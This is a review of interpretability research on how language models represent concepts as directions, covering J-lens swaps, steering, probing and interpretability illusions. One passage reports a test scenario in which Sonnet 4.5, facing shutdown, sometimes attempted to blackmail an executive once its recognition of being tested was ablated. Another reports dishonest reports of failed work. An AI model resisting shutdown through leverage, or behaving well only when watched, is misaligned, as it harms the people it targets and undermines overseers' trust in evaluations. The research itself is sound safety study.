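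Gupta and colleagues then tried sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations moved from one day's position straight towards the centre of the circle, not to a point between the two days. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shifted all seven positions together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters with few activations between them.

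This is good evidence that the gaps between the clusters don't represent times of day or mixtures of days. It doesn't settle whether other circles and curves are continuous, because there are only seven names for the days of the week. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing concepts that vary gradually, such as colour.

### Curves and rotations

An average is a concept that varies gradually. In a 2026 experiment, Sarfati and others gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model's predictions came to match the average and spread of the list. When they varied the average and kept the spread fixed, the activations moved along a curve. They call this curve a belief manifold because a position on it corresponds to the model's current estimate.

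Along a curve like this, no single direction represents "a higher average" everywhere. When Sarfati and others pushed activations in a straight line from one average to another, the predictions also became more spread out. When they followed the curve, the average changed but the spread stayed about the same. The activations were also not simply the sum of a point on one curve for the average and a point on another for the spread, which makes this a harder case for the linear representation hypothesis than the weekdays.

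The usual defence of directions is that a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. On a circle of radius 1, moving along a tangent for a distance equal to 10 degrees of arc ends only 0.015 from the point the same distance along the circle. For 60 degrees, the gap is 0.53. A steering vector can thus work well for small changes and fail for large ones. Sarfati and others found a similar pattern in probes. A probe that separated two nearby averages also worked for neighbouring values but not for distant ones, and the best direction changed smoothly along the curve.

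Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, apply the same idea to changes of meaning such as negation. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, usually of length 1. All the vectors then lie on a sphere, and adding a fixed vector would generally move them off it. Their method has three steps:

1. For each sentence and its negation, find the direction and distance of the shortest path between them over the sphere.
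2. Rotate all these paths so that they begin at the same point, and average them.
3. To negate a new sentence, rotate the average path to that sentence's position and follow it.

Across three models and seven languages, the predicted vectors for negation had a mean cosine similarity of 0.79 with the true ones. This number is hard to judge by itself because a sentence and its negation share most of their words and may already have similar vectors. The results are also for sentence embeddings, not the activations of a language model that generates text.

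Freenor and Alvarez see their method as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis, since the shortest path between two points on a sphere is the closest equivalent to a straight line. But the direction in which the method moves an activation depends on the sentence, so reading or steering negation this way would require a rule that gives a direction for each starting point.

### Concepts and their roles

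Adding concept vectors together loses information about how the concepts are related. If "spider" is (1, 0) and "ant" is (0, 1), then "the spider ate the ant" and "the ant ate the spider" both sum to (1, 1). Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this limit of the J-lens, whose word lists show which concepts are present but not how they are related.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models solve the problem by combining each concept with a role. In this scheme, known as a tensor product representation, concepts and roles both have vectors. To combine two, we multiply every number in one by every number in the other. Let the role of subject be (1, 0) and that of object (0, 1). Then

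"spider" as subject + "ant" as object = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

"ant" as subject + "spider" as object = (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The two sentences now have different activations. Each activation is still a sum of directions, but "spider" now has a plane, the span of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and its direction within that plane depends on its role in the sentence. A probe along (1, 1, 0, 0) would detect a spider in either role, while a probe along (1, 0, 0, 0) would detect a spider only when it is the subject.

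The scheme also explains why vector analogies work. Changing the object from "ant" to "bee" adds the same vector whatever the subject is, because everything else cancels. Zhang and McCoy fitted the structure to activations for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations and five verbs. In Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, it accounted for more than 60% of the variation at the full stop. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers, it accounted for 94% on average. When the researchers replaced these networks' real activations with the fitted ones, the networks gave the right output nearly every time.

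The evidence is stronger for the recurrent networks, because the researchers also tested the fitted activations in the networks themselves. For the large models, all the sentences had the same form and the researchers chose the roles in advance. A good fit also doesn't always rule out a simpler scheme, in which each pair of concept and role, such as "actor as subject", has its own unrelated direction. The fitted map can reproduce that scheme if the concept and role vectors have enough dimensions.

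### Hierarchies and made-up categories

Concepts also form hierarchies. For example, a spider is an arachnid, and an arachnid is an animal. Park and colleagues extended their theory to hierarchies in a later paper. They predicted that the vector for "animal" would be perpendicular, under the causal inner product, to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", so making a word more specifically about mammals would not change how strongly it is about animals. They also predicted that categories such as mammals, birds and fish would form the corners of a polytope, a shape like a triangle or pyramid in any number of dimensions. Both patterns appeared in Gemma-2B.

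Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* with five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, that should not show these patterns. They again got nearly perpendicular vectors and polytopes. They got the same result for animals when they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one. "Joy" was nearly perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

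The rescaling by Σ, which pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular, explains much of this. Suppose that after rescaling, "carrot", "Tuesday" and "violin" have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Put them into an invented category and give it their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference between "carrot" and the category is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its dot product with the category is

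2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0

So "carrot" relates to this category exactly as "mammal" is supposed to relate to "animal", and the three words form the corners of a triangle. In real models, the vocabulary has more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, so the vectors are only nearly perpendicular and the pattern holds approximately.

The sizes of the shapes may be somewhat informative. A reader commenting on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, a related blog post, described trying the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random tokens also formed polytopes, but the corners were closer to the centre than for animals. This is one informal check, and the patterns that Park and colleagues predicted remain poor evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy.

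A better test requires something that invented categories couldn't provide, such as correct predictions about new examples. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. For each level of a hierarchy, they averaged Jacobians to get a linear map from a child such as "Osaka" to its parent, "Japan", then inverted the map to get a direction for "part of Japan". For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

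In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction with the largest dot product belonged to the correct parent in 52% of cases for research topics and up to 93% for organisations. The researchers had kept only examples that the model answered correctly. Results at different levels could be inconsistent. For example, the method correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but then placed it among the fish.

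Sakata and colleagues also subtracted one parent's direction and added another's. This made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35% of cases for research topics and 67% for places. One such edit made the model label the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, but the same method failed to make it label LeBron James a tennis player.

The information about each hierarchy occupied a subspace of about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. Different domains had different subspaces, so the directions for places would not be much use for organisms. But parents and children were arranged similarly within each subspace.

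## Evidence that the model uses the directions

A probe or a lens can read a concept from a direction that no later layer uses. To find out whether later layers do use it, researchers edit the activation along that direction and watch the answer. The argument from such an experiment is:

1. The edit changes one concept and leaves the prompt, the weights and the rest of the activation as they were.
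2. The model's answer changes to the one that would be right if the concept were different.
3. The later layers process the edited activation in the same way as an ordinary one.
4. So the later layers read the concept from this direction in ordinary runs too.

Overlapping directions can make an edit change several concepts at once, and an unusual activation can trigger computations that never happen in ordinary runs. The argument is strongest when researchers predict a specific new answer, such as 6 for the number of legs on a spider, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting the correct answer of 8, but few would make it output 6.

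### Steering, ablation and swaps

In the example activation *h* = (3, 0.5, 2), the first axis is the direction for "spider", the second is the direction for "ant", and the third number stands for everything else.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation *h*, giving *h* + α*v*. Adding 2 units of "ant" gives (3, 2.5, 2), which has large components along both "spider" and "ant". Ablation subtracts the part of *h* that lies along a direction. Ablating "spider" gives (0, 0.5, 2), which has no "spider" component and only a small "ant" component.

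A swap exchanges the two values. The researcher puts the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix *V* and computes their weights in the activation, *c* = *V*†*h*, where *V*† is the pseudoinverse of *V*. With σ for the operation that exchanges the two weights, the edited activation is

*h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

In the example,

*c* = (3, 0.5)

σ(*c*) − *c* = (0.5, 3) − (3, 0.5) = (−2.5, 2.5)

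*h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*) = (3, 0.5, 2) + (−2.5, 2.5, 0) = (0.5, 3, 2)

"Ant" is now as strong as "spider" was, and the third number hasn't changed.

The pseudoinverse matters when the directions overlap. If "ant" pointed along (0.6, 0.8, 0), its dot product with *h* would be 2.2, but most of that would come from "spider". The pseudoinverse gives the weights that reproduce the first two numbers of *h* exactly, which are 2.625 for "spider" and 0.625 for "ant".

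Researchers sometimes double the change. Here that would give (−2, 5.5, 2), with a negative value for "spider" that might never occur in ordinary text.

### Erasing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, relies on the grammatical information that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it used from BERT's last-layer activations. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

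| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
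| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy before any edit. Erasing information about where phrases start did not reduce accuracy, although probes could easily find that information. Erasing part of speech reduced it far more than removing random directions did. The last row is weak evidence because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing almost any 738 of them would ruin the model.

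These predictions were easy because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, still a small loss. But the edit came after BERT's last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer require them by then. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find, so the information might remain in another form.

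### Swapping an unspoken step

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt about the animal that spins webs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swapping the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" at every position of the prompt changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6".

Swaps also changed words the model had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. After a swap of "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", so the model must use the planned rhyme to choose the words before it. Another test used a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small". Swapping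 the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

Anthropic's researchers tested swaps on 50 two-hop questions, replacing the true intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

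Some failures may occur because J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens, and a word like "Tchaikovsky" takes several. The researchers therefore built vectors for longer words from the average activation just before each word would appear. When they used these vectors to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names didn't have this effect.

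A swap could succeed without two-step reasoning if the vector for "spider" contained a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of "6". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers, and applied both kinds of swap at different depths. If swapping the intermediates worked because their vectors contained part of the answers, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap of intermediates took effect about 17% earlier at the median.

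*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, considers a subtler possibility. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. It might have a general direction for Frenchness, so that

"France" ≈ Frenchness + country

"Paris" ≈ Frenchness + capital city

The model could then get Frenchness from "champagne" and "capital city" from the question, and add them without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because it would change the shared Frenchness. This is a realistic worry because Hernandez and others had found linear maps for similar relations, such as one from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet".

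The review rejects this explanation because of the depth comparison. If "France" and "Paris" affected the answer through the same shared part, swapping either should work about equally well. But in the layers between the two steps, swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping the answer. When the reviewer repeated the experiment on an open model, swapping the answer worked better, so the review's argument may not hold for every model and set of questions.

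Arithmetic offers a cleaner test because the same number can replace different steps of one calculation. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate results are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49. Anthropic's researchers made three swaps in Sonnet 4.5, and each gave the answer that follows from the change:

| Swap | New top answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
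| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The vector for "63" led to 70 in one case and 133 in the other, which would be hard to explain if the vector just carried a trace of the answer. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition without using these J-lens directions.

### The same vector in different questions

If many parts of the model read the same direction for "France", replacing it with the direction for "China" should change the model's answer to any question about the country. The researchers made this swap in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent, and the model gave the correct answers for China.

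They repeated this with four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, asking four kinds of question about each group. Each kind of question allowed 12 swaps, for 192 trials in total. The right new answer came first in 76 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words, with months and animals in between.

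The overall rate of 40% therefore averages over one group where the method works very well and another where it fails. A shared direction such as Frenchness is also most plausible for countries, so the country trials are weaker evidence of separate reasoning steps than the arithmetic results. In most failures, the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may not use the J-space for small numbers in such questions, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number words.

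### A direction used for some tasks only

In one experiment, a concept was decodable in every task but affected only some of the answers. The model read a short Spanish passage that never named the language, and a question or instruction. The researchers then replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
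| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the language change partway through? (with a French sentence added) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. When the language's direction was swapped for another's, answers that named the language or reasoned from it almost always matched the new language, while the model's continuations of the passage and its answers about which sentence was foreign hardly changed. Monitoring the lens for "Spanish" would therefore correctly identify the passage's language in every case, but wouldn't show whether the model was using the concept. However, the swap didn't change the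 passage, so the model could still infer Spanish from its words when continuing the text.

A second experiment edited every position. Asked to continue a passage broken into lines of similar width, the model broke its own lines at about the right column, though no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping every count in the forties for the matching one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from "46" to "65". When it was asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". One would expect the line breaks to stay the same, because the swap had almost nothing to exchange in that task, but the result does show that the model must track line length along other directions when it only has to break lines.

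### Removing the strongest directions

The researchers also removed many concepts at once. At each position they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and ablated them across a band of layers. They spared any vector whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit wouldn't simply stop the model from giving its answer.

When the band was widest, the edit reduced two-hop accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but it changed most predictions on ordinary text far less. The model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text. Its performance on translation, summarising and completing analogies fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, which suggests that written steps can replace some of what the J-space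 holds.

Any large edit might hurt multi-step tasks first, so the fair comparison is with edits of other directions. The researchers included random directions as a control, but a random direction usually holds only a tiny part of an activation, so a good control should also match the size of the edit. They matched the size when they asked models to describe their stream of consciousness. Removing the J-space content made the descriptions much more mechanical, but other edits of the same size left them nearly unchanged.

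### Is the model just saying the word?

A J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word. Adding or removing it might therefore change what the model says without changing how it reasons. That explanation can't account for the change from "8" to "6", because the model says neither "spider" nor "ant".

In another, more direct test, the model read a sentence that implied a country, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. When Anthropic's researchers ablated the "France" direction in the early part of the middle layers, the model became about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. If the direction only encouraged the model to say the word, ablating it should have made this mistake less likely. Ablating another country's direction increased the mistakes only slightly.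 In later layers, ablating "France" did make the model less likely to say it, so the direction for the same word seems to play different roles at different depths.

The objection is stronger when the model writes a long text. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and found evidence of the executive's affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then ablated the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". With these vectors ablated, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

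They conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is less sure, because the ablation may have worked by stopping the model from writing "this is a test", and a model that has just written those words will continue differently from one that hasn't. Banning the same words from the output without changing the activations would show how much of the effect comes from writing them.

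The same doubt applies to a training experiment on Haiku 4.5. The researchers trained it to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it without interruptions. Its dishonesty score in reports about failed work fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but the same ablation left the untrained model at 0.25. The ablation therefore reversed most of the training's effect without making the original model less honest. But a model that is less likely to write words like "honestly" and "truth" may also be less likely to admit failure.

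### Directions built without the lens

All these edits use directions from the lens. To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers also built directions from mean differences. For the concept "China", they averaged the activations from prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average across all concepts in the experiment.

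They split each of these directions into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component was built from 25 J-lens vectors and accounted for about 10–15% of the variance. They then ran swaps on 90 two-hop questions.

| What they swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the mean difference | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
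| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The smaller part had more than twice the effect of the larger one. The last row shows a test of how the remainder gets its 28%. Later layers might compute the new concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, where the model uses it. To block this, the researchers held the J-space values at their levels from the unedited run, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

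This is strong evidence that the J-space part matters most, but the 6% probably understates what the remainder can do, because holding the J-space values fixed keeps the original concept there. If the swap replaces "China" with "France" in the remainder, "China" is still in the J-space at every layer. The result shows which part has more effect when the two conflict, but not what the remainder could do if the J-space contained neither country.

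The difference between the J-space part and the remainder was even clearer in a similar test of the model's reports. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" along the J-lens vectors made it report rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five answers 88% of the time. Swaps along the J-space part of the mean-difference vectors did so 59% of the time, and swaps along the remainder 5%, with both edits scaled to the same size. When the researchers held the J-space values fixed, editing the remainder had no effect.

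For the arithmetic problem, the researchers used mean differences without splitting them. In Opus 4.5, the lens shows 21 first, then 42, then 49. The researchers took the average activation for problems where the first intermediate result had some other value, subtracted the average for problems where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. Adding it at around layer 71, on their scale from 0 to 100, changed the answer as predicted, but adding it much earlier or later had no effect. The same edit for 42 worked at around layer 79, and the one for 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each edit worked where the lens first shows the corresponding number, even though the edits didn't depend on the lens.

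### Can an edit switch on an idle pathway?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can produce exactly the expected answer through a pathway that ordinary runs never use. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number *x* into the activation (*x*, 0, *x*) and then computes

output = 0 × first number + 2 × second number + 1 × third number

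The output always equals *x*, which reaches it only through the third number. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

Running the network on 1 and on 3 gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Suppose we copy the value along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first. The activations differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0), so the edited activation is (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as in the second run, so the edit appears to succeed even though the third number is still 1. The edit changed the output by turning part of the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, into a change in the second, which does affect the output but is normally 0.

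Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on which name comes first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in that MLP using distributed alignment search. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced this method, which trains a direction so that copying the value along it from one run to another changes the output as intended. The table gives the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong one that each edit removed, so the two names tie at 100%.

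| What they copied from a prompt with the names in the other order | Lead removed |
|---|---|
| The whole activation inside the MLP | −8% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect on the output | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Copying everything in the MLP slightly helped the model give the right name, yet copying a single direction removed nearly half of that name's lead. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, just as in the small network. An MLP can have many dimensions like this. In GPT-2 Small, it compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where J-lens edits take place, less prone to the problem.

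Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the small network, where rotating the activation would make the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal. They think real models are different because such a rotation would have to mix numbers from separate components.

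By November 2026, the debate had moved towards measuring the problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of each learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation. Copying requires no training, so it shows what the network itself produces. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the answer the opposite way. In GPT-2's MLP, that opposite shift would have to be about 55 percentage points.

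Copying only the part of an activation along a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole activation. On the CausalGym benchmark, the typical score for distributed alignment search, which learns such directions, is two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. This seems to be mainly because the training objective rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison would not flag the small network, because copying the part and copying the whole both change its output by 2.

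J-lens vectors avoid the problem with training because nobody fits them to make a particular swap succeed, but they can still include idle directions. The Jacobian of the small network is (0, 2, 1). Its second entry is nonzero because a derivative measures how the output would change if a number changed, even if that number never does. Copying along (0, 2, 1) gives the activation (1, 0.8, 1.4) and again an output of 3. The idle second number contributes 1.6 of the total change of 2 in the output.

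Mean differences are less vulnerable to this objection, because activations have the same value along an idle direction for every prompt, and that value cancels when we subtract one average from another. In the small network, the mean difference is proportional to (1, 0, 1). The arithmetic edits in Opus 4.5 are therefore less vulnerable than the swap of "spider" for "ant", although they could still create unusual combinations of values within an activation.

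### Why steering often fails

Steering with mean differences is popular because it takes little compute, but its results vary widely. Braun (2025) studied it in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Earlier work had found that steering worked for some of these sets and not others. Even in sets where it works on average, it can have no effect on some questions and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

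Steering along an average direction can push some answers the wrong way. Suppose the change from an agreeable to a disagreeable answer is (1, 0) for three questions and (−0.6, 0.8) for a fourth. The average change is (0.6, 0.2). Its dot product with each question's change is 0.6 for the first three but −0.2 for the fourth, so steering along the average pushes the fourth answer slightly the wrong way.

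Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences in the training data pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were further apart along the steering vector. In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai confirmed the second pattern on 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They measured how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer grew as they added more of the vector. That rate correlated at 0.76 with the squared distance between the two groups' means divided by the variance within the groups. The correlation was still 0.74 when they controlled for the dataset or the layer. All the questions were multiple choice, so the result may not apply to free text.

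Braun suggests that the pattern arises because some behaviours have no single direction, so steering along one can only approximate them. Another explanation is that a good direction exists, but the mean difference misses it because other concepts get mixed in. Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data partly supports the second explanation, because every concept in it had a true direction and the ratio still varied with how well the mean difference matched that direction. Poor steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a direction for the concept or doesn't use one.

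Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions.

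## Rival explanations of lens readouts

The swaps and ablations in the previous section tested directions for concepts that the researchers chose. Someone who applies a lens to a new text usually just reads the list of words, which can look meaningful for reasons that have little to do with what the model is computing.

Discussions of such lists often run three claims together:

- Language models have directions for concepts, and later layers use them.
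- The Jacobian lens (J-lens) finds many of these directions.
- The directions together form a "global workspace", like the one that some neuroscientists believe the brain has.

The evidence that models store intermediate results along directions, and that the lens finds some of them, doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain. If neuroscientists gave up the workspace theory, swapping "spider" for "ant" would still change Claude's answer from "8" to "6". The directions could also exist without the lens finding them, since researchers can look for them with mean differences instead. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the claims about directions and the lens but takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain.

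### Words that rank high in any text

Some words might rank high whatever the activation contains. In GPT-2, the final normalisation adds a fixed vector β after rescaling the activation. The scores from a J-lens therefore have two parts:

scores = *W*ᵤ rescaled(*Jh*) + *W*ᵤβ

The second part is the same for every text. An independent hobbyist who tested the J-lens on GPT-2 small found that it correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency, so frequency accounts for about 43% of its variation. A lens whose output didn't depend on the text would still tend to rank common tokens first.

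On 60 texts, the J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at every layer. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, although it might be expected to do better there because it counts effects at later positions. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the two lenses were nearly equal at one layer, and the J-lens did worse at the other 22. Subtracting the fixed scores made both lenses much worse. At the first layer, the typical rank of the right token fell from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Much of their apparent success at that layer was therefore a preference for common tokens. This preference can't explain the difference between the lenses, because the J-lens still did worse at every layer once the fixed scores were subtracted.

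When the hobbyist kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the J-lens matrix, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, apparently reversing the result. But across all 60 texts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often among the likely next tokens, so a lens that always ranks them highly can get a good average rank.

This is good evidence that ignoring the text can improve a lens's rank-based score. A simple programming error is unlikely, because replacing the matrix with the identity gave exactly the logit lens, as it should. But the result is weak evidence about word lists from Claude. GPT-2 is small and old, the logit lens works unusually well on it, and the hobbyist used at most 150 texts to fit the J-lens. Llama, Qwen and many other newer models use a normalisation that adds no fixed vector, so they can't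 have this bias. A list full of commas is also easy to recognise as a failure, and word frequency alone would not put "spider" at the top.

A better test for Claude is to change one detail of a prompt, because a fixed preference would produce the same words either way. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user writes that they took Tylenol and the pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is normal, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. Several words after the dose, the top lens words included "safe" and "maximum" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the dangerous one.

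Some tokens can have an advantage even without a fixed score. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* suggests that English tokens may have longer output vectors than tokens from other languages, which would make their scores vary more. Suppose the scores of unrelated tokens follow a bell curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary tokens and 1.2 for tokens with longer vectors. By chance, about 1.6 in 10,000 ordinary tokens will score above 3.6, compared with 13.5 in 10,000 tokens with longer vectors. English words could then dominate the top of a list for a Chinese text, even if the model had no preference for English.

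### Neighbours in the vocabulary

Related words tend to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix. The J-lens multiplies every row by the same matrix, so their J-lens vectors are usually similar too. Suppose an activation points exactly along the "spider" vector, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "spiders" and 0.5 with "web". Those two words would then get cosine scores of 0.8 and 0.5. Among 100,000 unrelated tokens with random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the highest score would be only about 0.07. "Spiders" and "web" would therefore rank above all of them, although the activation contains only one concept, so related words at the top of a list shouldn't be counted as independent pieces of evidence.

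When Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, its top lens words included "whale", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Having "submarine" among them doesn't show that Claude was computing something about submarines.

Anthropic's researchers partly allow for this in their instructions to an AI agent that reads the lists. They tell it to look for families of related words rather than one exact term, and to treat an idea as more credible if it appears at several layers. Repetition across layers can rule out a random error in one layer's matrix. But whatever a layer writes to the residual stream usually remains there for the next layers, so if the lens confuses two neighbouring concepts at one layer, it may well confuse them at the following layers too.

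### What follows from how the lens is built

A J-lens vector is defined as a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word, so lens readouts must be somewhat related to what the model says. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" is prominent in the lens just before the model answers "Soccer". This result confirms that the lens works as designed, but it is little evidence of how the model reasons.

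The swap of "spider" for "ant" goes further because the model says neither word. So does an experiment in which the model chose between A and B. The researchers showed it a series of past choices, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was prominent in the lens. Exchanging the directions for repeating and switching reversed the model's choice, even though its answer was a single letter.

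In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model said the word when it had to identify the thought, but not earlier in its reply. Given how the lens is built, we would expect some increase in "lightning", but we would not expect the increase to depend on the question.

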